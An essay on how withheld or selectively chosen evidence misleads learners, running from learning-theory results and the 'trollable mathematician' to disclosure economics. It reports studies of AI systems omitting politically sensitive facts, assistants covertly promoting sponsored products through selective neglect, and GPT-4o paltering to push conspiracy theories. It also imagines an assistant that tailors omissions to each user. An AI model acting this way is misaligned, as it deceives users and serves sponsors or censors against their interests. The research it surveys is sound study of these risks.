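Asking questions helps more. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) prove in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can identify the right language in any countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) if it can keep asking whether particular strings belong to the language and always gets a true answer. In this example, it would only have to ask about 6.

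### Missing evidence and false evidence

Fulk and Jain (1989), in *Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Information*, compared the effects of false data, missing data, and both at once. Some of their learners had to identify languages, while others saw the inputs and outputs of a function and had to find a program that computes it. For functions, missing data are strictly worse than false data. Some collections of functions remain learnable when the data include any finite number of false entries but not when a single true entry is missing, and the reverse never happens.

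A function has only one output for each input. If someone adds a false entry but cannot remove the true one, the learner will eventually see two outputs for the same input. It can discard every such input, which turns false data into missing data, but it cannot do the reverse.

Losing one entry can matter a great deal if that entry is a hint, such as the number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner given three false hints alongside the true one has four programs to test against the other entries. Without the true hint, it has to search all possible programs, and for some collections no search method ever settles on the right one.

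*Learning and Extending Sublanguages* (Jain and Kinber, 2008) sets a weaker goal for the learner, which may see only part of the target language and has to find a grammar that covers what it has seen. This suggests that another way to deal with omission is for the learner to try to say only true things, rather than try to recover the whole truth.

### True statements from incomplete evidence

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a goal of this kind in 2024. In their model, called generation in the limit, the learner must produce new members of the language, much as a language model produces new sentences, and must eventually stop making mistakes. It does not have to identify the language. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable collection of languages, including those in which identification is impossible.

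Mehrotra and colleagues describe one way to do this. At step *n*, the learner takes the first *n* candidates on its list and removes any that lack an example it has seen. It then goes through the remaining candidates in order, keeping only the strings they all share, and stops before this shared set would become finite. It names a new string from that set. True examples never rule out the true language, so from some point on, every string the learner names belongs to that language.

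This method still works when the sender omits examples, as long as the sender shows infinitely many true ones. A learner that sees only multiples of 4 will name another multiple of 4, which is correct whether the language is the multiples of 4 or all the even numbers. But it will never name 6. It avoids errors by naming only examples that all the remaining candidate languages contain, so the sender can still control how much of the truth it covers.

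*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives an exact measure of this. It puts the members of the language in a fixed order and measures the share that the learner covers in the long run, not counting repeats of the sender's examples. If the sender shows a share α of the language, the best method guarantees that the learner covers at least α/2. A learner who sees the whole language can therefore be sure of covering half of it, and one who sees a tenth can be sure of only 5%.

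The learner is more vulnerable if the sender can also insert falsehoods. Mehrotra and colleagues show that the learner can eventually avoid errors, even with unlimited omissions and infinitely many false examples, as long as the share of false examples shrinks towards zero. But it can no longer be sure of covering any positive share of the language.

Restricting the sender's choice of order restores some coverage. In one model, the *n*th true example must come from the first *M* × *n* members of the language, so the sender cannot keep putting very hard examples before easy ones. The learner can then cover almost 1/(2*M*) of the language. The restriction also limits omission, because a sender who shows *n* different examples from the first *M* × *n* members has shown 1/*M* of them. Identifying the language remains mostly impossible.

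These guarantees apply to countable collections. For uncountable collections, Bai and colleagues prove that a single omission can make generation impossible. A simple example can be built from their paper, using two kinds of languages that are sets of integers. Languages of the first kind contain every integer from some point upwards, and those of the second contain 0 and every negative integer. Either kind may also contain any of the other integers. A learner who knows the kind can succeed by counting up for the first or down for the second, but Bai and colleagues prove that no learner can succeed without knowing it. If every language of the first kind also contains a special marker, the learner can count down until it sees the marker and then count up. A sender who omits only the marker makes the problem unsolvable.

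Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relax the goal further by letting the learner keep making mistakes forever at a limited rate. The learner can then succeed on some additional collections. For others, the adversary can stop the learner from ever producing a correct string, even though the adversary eventually shows it every member of the language.

### The trollable mathematician

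A perfect reasoner who knows the axioms of mathematics would learn nothing new from being shown a proof, because the axioms already imply everything that can be proved from them. Real reasoners have to estimate how likely a statement is to be true until they see a proof or a refutation. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the AI researcher Abram Demski shows that someone can push these estimates up or down at will by choosing which valid proofs to present.

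Demski's mathematician is a computer program that assigns a probability to every sentence of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In the simplest version of the argument, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the program's probabilities respect the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The program never gives a theorem a probability of zero, and it updates by Bayes' rule whenever it is shown a proof of a theorem.

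Suppose a troll wants to lower the probability of a sentence *x* that the mathematician is unsure about. The troll finds a theorem *t* that the mathematician would consider no more than 50% likely if *x* were true. Such a theorem always exists, because otherwise anyone could tell provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether the mathematician's program put them above 50% assuming *x*, and logicians have proved that no program can separate the two.

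The troll then presents a proof of "*x* implies *t*". This is a theorem, because *t* is a theorem and every sentence implies it. Suppose the mathematician had these beliefs before seeing the proof.

| | *t* is true | *t* is false |
|---|---|---|
| *x* is true | 20% | 30% |
| *x* is false | 20% | 30% |

The proof rules out the 30% in which *x* is true and *t* is false. That leaves 20% for *x* and 50% against it, so the probability of *x* falls from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%. Each proof of this kind at least halves the odds, so ten of them bring even odds below 1 to 1,000. The troll can instead raise the probability by doing the same with "not *x*".

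The trick depends on the troll omitting another theorem, "not *x* implies *t*." A proof of it would rule out the other 30% and bring the mathematician back to 50%.

Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a widely used principle of set theory, implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may start to doubt the axiom. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, he argues that trolling is fairly easy, because a troll with less computing power can use theorems that each shift the odds by a smaller amount.

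A troll can keep the mathematician badly wrong about a sentence until someone proves or refutes it. But Demski was more worried that mathematicians might do this to themselves by happening to look for proofs in a misleading order.

### A prior that resists trolling

Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested to Demski that the mathematician goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of taking the source into account. Eisenstat gives every sentence a fixed positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The mathematician imagines that nature announces true sentences by drawing them at random according to these weights, skipping any that simple logic shows to contradict earlier announcements. When it sees a proof of a sentence, it updates both on the sentence and on the fact that this sentence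 came next.

Suppose *x* and "not *x*" each have a weight of 1%. Until the announcements settle whether *x* is true, nature always has at least a 1% chance of announcing *x* next, so the probability of *x* can't fall below 1%. By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 99%. The probabilities also converge in the long run, to values that depend on which sentences nature announces but not on their order. A troll therefore can't gain a lasting advantage from the order of the proofs, but may still influence the final probabilities by withholding some proofs for ever.

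This protection is weaker than it sounds. A reader of Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) pointed out that the weights must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. At most 100 can have a weight of 1% or more. If *x* and "not *x*" each have a weight of one in a million, a troll may be able to move the mathematician from near certainty that *x* is false to near certainty that it is true.

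The mathematician also never learns how the sender selects evidence. Another comment in the same discussion compares it to someone watching a person reveal only blue blocks from a mixed collection. After a long run of blue, an ordinary observer would expect the next block to be blue, but Eisenstat's mathematician keeps expecting the original mixture. It has a model of how the evidence was selected, as a sophisticated learner should, but can't revise that model when the model is wrong.

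### Four properties that cannot go together

Could a learner resist trolls and also learn the sender's rule for choosing evidence? Demski gave a reason for doubt in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). He argued that no learner who updates by Bayes' rule can have all four of these properties:

1. It has a rich set of hypotheses. For any set of statements that a program could list one by one, it gives some probability to the sender listing exactly that set.
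2. It believes that the sender is honest. If the sender claims something, the learner is certain that it is true.
3. Its beliefs are minimally consistent, which means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 100%.
4. Its beliefs are computable, so that a program could work out the probability it gives to any statement.

To see why, take a learner with the first three properties and a sender who starts to list the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Suppose the learner initially gives a 1% probability to the exact list the sender is following. Each statement that matches the next item on that list rules out some of the alternatives. Once the initial probabilities of the remaining alternatives add up to only 0.5%, the learner's confidence in the list is 1/1.5, or about 67%.

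For any theorem that the sender has not yet claimed, the learner is at least 67% sure that the sender will claim it one day. The learner is also certain that whatever the sender claims is true, so it must already be at least 67% sure of the theorem. The same is true of every other theorem, and by the third property, every sentence that the axioms refute has a probability of at most 33%. If a program could compute these beliefs, it could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking which have probabilities above 50%. No program can do that, so the learner does not have the fourth property.

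The sender in this argument is simple. The learner can predict each statement by running the same theorem-listing program, and the sender could work slowly enough for the learner to keep up. But to correct exactly for the sender's selection, the learner also has to account in advance for everything the sender will ever say.

Demski called the claim a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gave only an informal sketch of a proof. If he is right, under his assumptions no program can carry out the exact Bayesian remedy for filtered evidence. This doesn't show that the learner will be deceived. The sender in the proof says only true things and eventually reveals every theorem, and the uncomputable beliefs favour the truth. A program that falls short of the ideal might just remain unsure about theorems it hasn't seen yet.

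Learners can also avoid the problem by considering fewer possibilities. The learner in the drug example considered only two, four trials or ten, and could work out the exact answer in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Honesty, logic and deception

Real learners are never certain that a sender is perfectly honest, but Demski argued that a similar problem arises if they merely consider perfect honesty possible. What they would believe if the sender were honest is then uncomputable, which he considered almost as bad. The usual problem of filtered evidence also already assumes that the evidence is true. The argument does not apply to a learner who treats no observation as completely reliable. Demski did not find that solution appealing but admitted that he had no strong argument against it.

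Other critics said that the result had little to do with filtered evidence. In their view, the difficulty comes from expecting the learner to know everything that a theorem-listing program will ever produce, and would arise whether or not the sender was honest. A learner can believe in a model of the sender without having worked out all its consequences. Demski answered that Bayesian probability has no room for this distinction, because a learner who accepts a hypothesis must accept everything it implies at once. He also said that the proof used very little logic, and that related problems could be very hard to compute even for much simpler senders. (The hardness result of Estornell and colleagues concerns the sender's calculations, not the learner's.)

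The critics were largely right about what the result shows. Demski agreed that, as a research finding, it would be better presented as evidence that nobody can extend Eisenstat's prior to learn richer patterns. He reached it by thinking about filtered evidence, but it does not describe a technique a dishonest sender could use.

He also had no practical example of the problem. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* gives one, in which news sources belong to two camps and each camp has some reliable members who report selected facts. Readers who believe either camp will find most of its sources credible and most of the other camp's sources unreliable, so either belief will seem to be confirmed. Commenters asked for a precise mathematical statement and a proof, which the post lacks, and pointed out that people can often read the law, court ruling or scientific paper for themselves.

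A learner can also give up exact Bayesian updating. Garrabrant and colleagues did this in 2016 with logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical sentences. It sets the prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If a troll kept pushing a price up and down, a program could buy low and sell high indefinitely, so the swings must die out. Each program can specialise in one type of sentence, and none has to work out everything the sender will ever say. In his illustrated post, Demski called logical induction the gold standard for reasoning under this kind of uncertainty.

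The ideal learner's guarantees apply only in the long run, and its prices can be badly wrong for a long time first. It also cannot make up for evidence that never arrives. If the sender never reveals whether 6 belongs to the language, a bet on 6 will never pay out.

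## Omission by governments, platforms and AI systems

In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". More than 50 million people saw it on Facebook, according to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The headline gave no idea how often such deaths happen by coincidence. Suppose one healthy adult in 1,000 dies unexpectedly each year. Of a million people vaccinated, about 38 would then die within two weeks even if the vaccine were harmless. Newspapers may report some of those deaths but won't report the people who stayed well. Readers therefore see filtered evidence, even if no editor meant to mislead them.

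Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how far stories like this one put Americans off vaccination. In experiments with a total of 18,725 participants, they measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories affected intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers then used machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021, and weighted each prediction by the link's views.

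False stories did more damage per view, but few people saw them. Posts containing false claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. A rough estimate of their effect on the average user is therefore

0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.06 percentage points,

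and the full model gives 0.05. Stories that fact-checkers had not flagged, but which implied that vaccines were harmful, received hundreds of millions of views. Their estimated effect was 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the same figure of 46 from the paper itself.

The figure only roughly compares truths with lies, because "unflagged" means only that no fact-checker had marked the link as false, and some unflagged stories may be false. The estimate also relies on what people said they intended to do after seeing headlines, and it assumes that these effects carry over to Facebook and add up from one view to the next. Still, even if the true effect of the unflagged stories were a tenth of the estimate, it would be much larger than that of the flagged ones.

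The study is good evidence that largely accurate stories can affect beliefs on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about omission, because it compares different stories rather than the same story with and without the missing context. It also does not show a single actor controlling the selection. Weatherall and colleagues' simulated propagandist chose every result it passed on, whereas here thousands of journalists and millions of users each made their own choices.

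### What language models leave out about politics

When a chatbot refuses to discuss a politician, the user at least knows that information is being withheld. If it fluently describes the politician's career but leaves out the war crimes, the user may never suspect that anything is missing. This kind of omission is hard to identify from outside, because the model may lack information about the crimes or may just be giving a short answer.

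Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to separate these cases. They asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, using every official United Nations language, of the six, that the model supported. They then analysed the 156,486 answers.

Another language model compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary of the person. The researchers set aside answers that described somebody else as hallucinations (8.8% of answers) and counted those that gave no real information as refusals (3.3%). They then checked whether the remaining answers credited the person with, or accused them of, anything covered by lists of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals. A model had omitted a point if it left out something that at least 80% of the models with usable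 answers mentioned. For example, the models agreed on at least one criminal accusation against each of 310 figures born in a group of developed countries, and GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

Two of the three Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more often when asked about Chinese figures. DeepSeek refused to answer a question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo. The third, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omission. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and the Russian YandexGPT also omitted more than most models. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

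The omission rates are much less reliable than the refusal rates. The models agreed on a criminal accusation for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT also wrote shorter answers than the others, which may explain some of their omissions. Noels and colleagues add that most of the models are Western, so a non-Western model that merely reflects a different perspective may appear to suppress information.

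The 80% rule can also hide omissions. If all 14 models give usable answers, at least 12 must mention an accusation before the audit counts its absence as an omission. Suppose DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan all leave out the same massacre. At most 11 of the 14 models, or 79%, can then mention it, so the audit will record no omission.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's final answers with the reasoning it writes before them. DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but its reasoning and answers often differed on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for collective action. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, a lack of information can't explain the omission.

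Another way is to change only the country named in a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when the request involved mobilising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. The comparison between countries shows that the models were able to do the task. The study measured refusals, which users can see, but researchers could use the same design just as well to look for omissions.

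Governments can influence what a model says through rules that companies enforce with filters or training. Chinese rules, for example, require generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek's R1 model behaved as if censored in several languages, and that models trained to imitate it did the same. This suggests that the censorship came from training, because a filter on DeepSeek's own service would not carry over to other models.

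A state can also affect models it does not regulate. According to Noels and colleagues, Ahmed and Knockel found in 2024 that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when they write in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censors had already removed those topics from much of the text available in Simplified Chinese. If so, the model is itself a learner trained only on selected evidence, and its answers pass the gaps on to users.

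These audits provide evidence of omission, but they did not measure what readers came to believe, and they cannot show whether years of such answers would change anyone's worldview. Most of the models that Noels and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer versions may behave differently.

### Assistants that work for a sponsor

An assistant's instructions may also conflict with its user's interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly made one in five of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

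| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

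The assistants rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and raised doubts about the others, which often got only a flat, brief description. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant did more to raise doubts about the alternatives or describe them briefly. Praise did not predict their choices, possibly because nearly every conversation contained it. Salvi and colleagues liken the overall pattern to "selective neglect".

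It is uncertain how much of the effect came from neglect, because the assistants chose their own tactics in response to each conversation. They also often embellished the sponsored books, so selected truths alone did not produce the 61%. But the figure directly measures control over a choice. The instruction to promote raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, compared with an assistant that described every book neutrally.

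The readers had little to lose, since the sponsored books were picked at random and so were no worse than the rest on average. When participants learned what had happened, only about 5% more of them gave up their book for a dollar. Concealment also made the assistants less useful to the sponsor. Assistants told to hide their intent described the other books more fully, and fewer people chose the sponsored ones.

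The conflict is sharper when the sponsored product is clearly worse for the user. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the operator gently encouraged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that experiment by testing four prompts that users could add to protect themselves. The best one, as the title suggests, asks for a table. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. A table puts the cheaper flight next to the more expensive one, but the user has to think of asking for it, and the assistant still decides which flights to include.

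Companies do not appear to be openly letting advertisers influence their assistants' answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews the platforms' own documents, which mostly describe clearly labelled ads that are separate from the answer. ChatGPT's ads, for instance, may appear below its responses. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes less visible possibilities, including payments that lead an assistant to draw on some sources instead of others. A user would have trouble noticing this because every sentence in the answer could be true.

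Tests for deception in AI systems may also miss misleading omissions. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a judge assessing models' answers is told not to count "benign omission" as deceptive, such as shortening an answer or leaving out irrelevant details. The exception is reasonable, because every answer omits something, but the judge then faces the same difficulty as Simion's fact-checkers.

### Persuasion with and without lies

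*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a language model. When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, average belief rose by 11.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When they told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points.

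Part of the difference arose because, in about 15% of the conversations under the accuracy rule, the model failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so the model was mostly using accurate claims to support false conclusions.

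This comes closest of these experiments to testing selected truths, though imperfectly. The fact-check still rated 5.9% of the claims made under the accuracy rule as false, compared with 22.8% without the rule. But belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, or misleading with true statements. They checked whether each claim was true but not what the model had left out, so the omissions are inferred.

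The accuracy rule also favored a model arguing against the theories, which lowered belief by about 11 points under the rule, almost as much as without it. In the experiments that allowed lying, a second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief. A half-truth would be harder to correct, since it contains no false claim to rebut.

Only one result from this study is relevant to worldviews. After discussing one conspiracy theory with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, people also became more inclined to believe others that the conversation had not covered. That suggests a broader change in how they saw the world. But the finding was exploratory, and this model was allowed to lie, so the change cannot be attributed to omission.

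Political persuasion seems to depend even less on lies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven other approaches did, including storytelling and moral appeals. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

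They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This hardly tested whether lies add persuasive power, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More usefully, they found that among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with people, including elite debaters who had prepared their arguments. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their advantage seems to have come from volume, as they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

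Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Thirteen groups are too few to conclude much from that gap. But individual listeners also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were only slightly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

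This fits the results on conspiracy theories. On most political questions, each side has plenty of true claims to draw on, so a persuader can fill a conversation with them and has little need to lie. Fewer true claims support a false conspiracy theory, so a persuader who stops lying becomes somewhat less persuasive.

Hackenburg's studies show an effect on beliefs, but neither compared a one-sided selection of facts with a complete one, so they don't measure how much of the effect comes from omission. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

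### When one assistant does all the searching

Newspaper readers can usually find out what a paper omitted, because rival papers cover the same events and critics can read the same page. On a social network, someone can add a note with the missing context to a widely seen post. A conversation with an AI assistant is private, so other people usually can't point out what it omitted. If the assistant also searches for sources and summarises them, the user may not see the sources it rejected or what it cut from the ones it used.

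An AI assistant can leave out different facts for different people. Suppose a drug causes both drowsiness and weight gain. Ann, who drives for a living, would refuse it if she knew about the drowsiness, and Ben would refuse it if he knew about the weight gain. A leaflet that mentions either side effect will put one of them off, and a leaflet that mentions neither will look suspicious. An assistant that knows what each would object to can warn Ann only about weight gain and Ben only about drowsiness. Each gets a true and apparently frank answer, and both take the drug.

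Ann and Ben would discover the trick if they compared their answers, but they have no particular reason to. Even if they did, a difference would not prove much, since an honest assistant also gives different answers to people with different questions and needs. Outside auditors face a similar problem. The audit by Noels and colleagues used the same impersonal request every time, so it would not reveal an omission that the assistant makes only for professional drivers.

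The book *Raising AI* (2025) calls half-truths "neginformation" and argues that AI systems could predict people's biases and choose the omissions that best fit what each person already likes or dislikes. It offers no measurements, and the evidence on personalisation in general is mixed. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

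Those experiments tailored the arguments people heard. Withholding facts chosen for each person could be much more powerful in a case like Ann's, where a single fact would settle her decision. Omitting one consideration may make little difference to somebody weighing dozens of them about immigration or tax.

A sponsor could also gain more control by influencing the search. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, each of the assistant's searches returned the five books that best matched its query, and the researchers then made one of the five sponsored at random. Sponsorship therefore didn't affect which books the search returned, and the assistant could only affect how people saw them. If a sponsor had also chosen the five books, the search could have left out a better one. Participants probably wouldn't have noticed, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

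One company may supply the assistant that millions of people use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could influence political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. It could also influence them by deciding which facts its models mention. Someone who relied on one assistant for years would receive its selection of facts on every subject, so omission might shape their worldview as well as their individual beliefs. The conversations in the 2026 persuasion experiments on political attitudes typically lasted 14 minutes and dealt with a single policy.

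## What a learner can infer from silence

A user who cannot see what an assistant left out can still wonder why it did not mention something. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this can be enough to bring about full disclosure. As Gao (2022) summarises their result in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, a sender ends up disclosing all its evidence if the learner knows that the sender has evidence and wants to make something look good.

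In a hypothetical town, inspectors give every restaurant a hygiene grade from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally common. A restaurant may display its certificate or keep it hidden, but cannot alter it. Diners spend more the higher they think the grade is.

To see how unravelling works, suppose every restaurant hides its certificate at first. Diners expect the average grade, which is 3. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 lose money by being taken for a 3, so they put their certificates up. The empty windows now belong to restaurants with grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so restaurants with a 3 do better to show theirs. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so restaurants with a 2 show theirs too, and diners can then infer that a restaurant with an empty window has a 1.

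The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a restaurant truthfully advertises "grade 3 or better", diners should assume that it has a 3, because a restaurant with a 4 would have said so. As *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) explains, every sender wants to distinguish itself from all the worse ones.

If this always worked, omission could never mislead a sophisticated learner. But it depends on five premises:

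1. The evidence is verifiable, so the sender can withhold it but not forge it.
2. The learner knows that the sender has the evidence.
3. Disclosing it costs nothing.
4. The learner knows what the sender wants.
5. The learner is sophisticated enough to follow the chain.

The example also assumes that diners spend a little more for every rise in the expected grade. Suppose instead that they will eat anywhere with an expected grade of at least 3. If every window is empty, the expected grade is 3 and every restaurant is full. A restaurant with a 5 gains nothing by showing its certificate, so the chain may never start, and some diners eat at restaurants with a 1. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* notes that disclosure can be incomplete in this way when the learner has a limited number of actions. The diners could prevent this by refusing to eat anywhere with an empty window.

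Without the first premise, a learner can infer nothing from silence. If restaurants could print their own certificates, every restaurant would display a 5, and diners would expect a 3 again. The premise is often realistic, though. Gao points out that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete.

### Senders who may have nothing to show

Silence is more suspicious when the evidence ought to exist. In *On Bounded Distrust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagines a news channel that reports a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium but has no footage. He would wonder what was going on, because there should be cameras everywhere. The lack of footage would not trouble him if the report came from a place without cameras.

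Ronald Dye studied this problem in 1985. Suppose the inspectors have visited only half of the town's restaurants, and diners do not know which half. Quality is now equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and a certificate shows it exactly. Each restaurant wants diners to estimate its quality as highly as possible.

Inspected restaurants will hide results below some cut-off, *t*. Out of 1,000 restaurants, 500 have no certificate, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 500 × *t* have a certificate and hide it, and their average quality is *t*/2. The average quality behind an empty window is therefore

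(500 × 0.5 + 500*t* × *t*/2) / (500 + 500*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*).

A restaurant exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by showing its certificate and by hiding it, since otherwise it and its neighbours would change what they do. So *t* must equal the estimate for an empty window. That gives

*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and so *t* = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

About 207 restaurants hide their certificates, and diners estimate the quality of each of the 707 restaurants with empty windows at 0.414. A restaurant with a result of 0.1 looks 0.314 better to diners if it hides its certificate.

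Unravelling does start here. If every window is empty, diners estimate 0.5, so restaurants above 0.5 show their certificates and the estimate falls to 0.417. A few more restaurants then show theirs, and the estimate settles at 0.414. It cannot fall further because the 500 restaurants with no certificate to show keep up the average for empty windows.

The diners are well calibrated, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, because 0.414 is the true average for restaurants with empty windows. Their suspicion also limits the sender's control, since no restaurant can get an estimate above 0.414 by staying silent. This protects the diners more when they are surer that a restaurant has been inspected because, as *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains, silence is more likely to mean concealment when the sender is more likely to have evidence.

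| Chance that the restaurant has a certificate | Estimate for an empty window |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 |
| 50% | 0.414 |
| 90% | 0.240 |
| 99% | 0.091 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even a 1% chance that a restaurant has an innocent excuse lets the worst one pass for a 0.091.

A sender can also avoid having anything to hide by choosing carefully what to investigate. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes a sender that makes this choice in private. The sender reveals everything it has found, under a mild condition on what it can prove. The learner still gets only part of the truth, because the sender looked only for things it would be willing to reveal.

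### Many pieces of evidence

If a restaurant can have at most one certificate, showing it proves that the restaurant is hiding nothing. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out that a sender who may have several pieces of evidence can show some and keep the rest, so showing evidence no longer proves that nothing is hidden.

Gao studies senders with large datasets. Suppose patients improve 70% of the time on a good drug and 40% of the time on a poor one. A company may have data on any number of patients up to 1,000. If it has a poor drug and 1,000 patients, about 400 improved and 600 did not. If it leaves out 429 of those who did not improve, 70% of the remaining 571 patients improved, which looks the same as the complete record of a good drug tested on 571 patients.

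A company with a good drug and more than 571 patients can still prove its case by showing more than 400 successes, which no poor drug could produce. One with a good drug but only 100 patients cannot do this, so regulators will doubt its results even though it has hidden nothing. If regulators knew how much data each company had, no company could gain by dropping failures. Gao finds that the more uncertain they are about the amount of data, the more companies can imitate better ones.

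A sender may also do well to admit some bad news. In *Strategic argumentation*, Dziuda (2011) imagines an investor who asks an adviser about a fund. The adviser can prove any argument for or against it, but he cannot prove that he has mentioned them all, and the investor does not know how many there are. The adviser may be honest and reveal everything, or he may be a persuader who wants her to buy the fund however bad it is. Dziuda shows that in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy) the persuader gives arguments on both sides. An honest adviser would rarely have only favourable arguments, so a one-sided list would look suspicious.

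The equations in her working paper, Dziuda (2006), *Strategic Argumentation*, show how the investor should read such a report. Suppose half of all advisers are honest and half are persuaders. The investor's adviser gives ten arguments for the fund, and she thinks any number of arguments against it from 0 to 20 is equally likely. If he mentions six or fewer against, she should estimate that about 60% of all the arguments favour the fund, regardless of the exact number he mentions. If he mentions seven or more, she can conclude that he is honest and believe the report as it stands.

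In equilibrium, the learner draws the same conclusion from a report with no arguments against the fund as from one with six. Fewer arguments mean a better fund if the adviser is honest, but more hidden arguments if he is a persuader. Persuaders with the most to hide send the most one-sided reports, and the two effects cancel out. A persuader whose fund has 20 arguments against it can therefore get the learner to estimate 60% when the truth is 33%.

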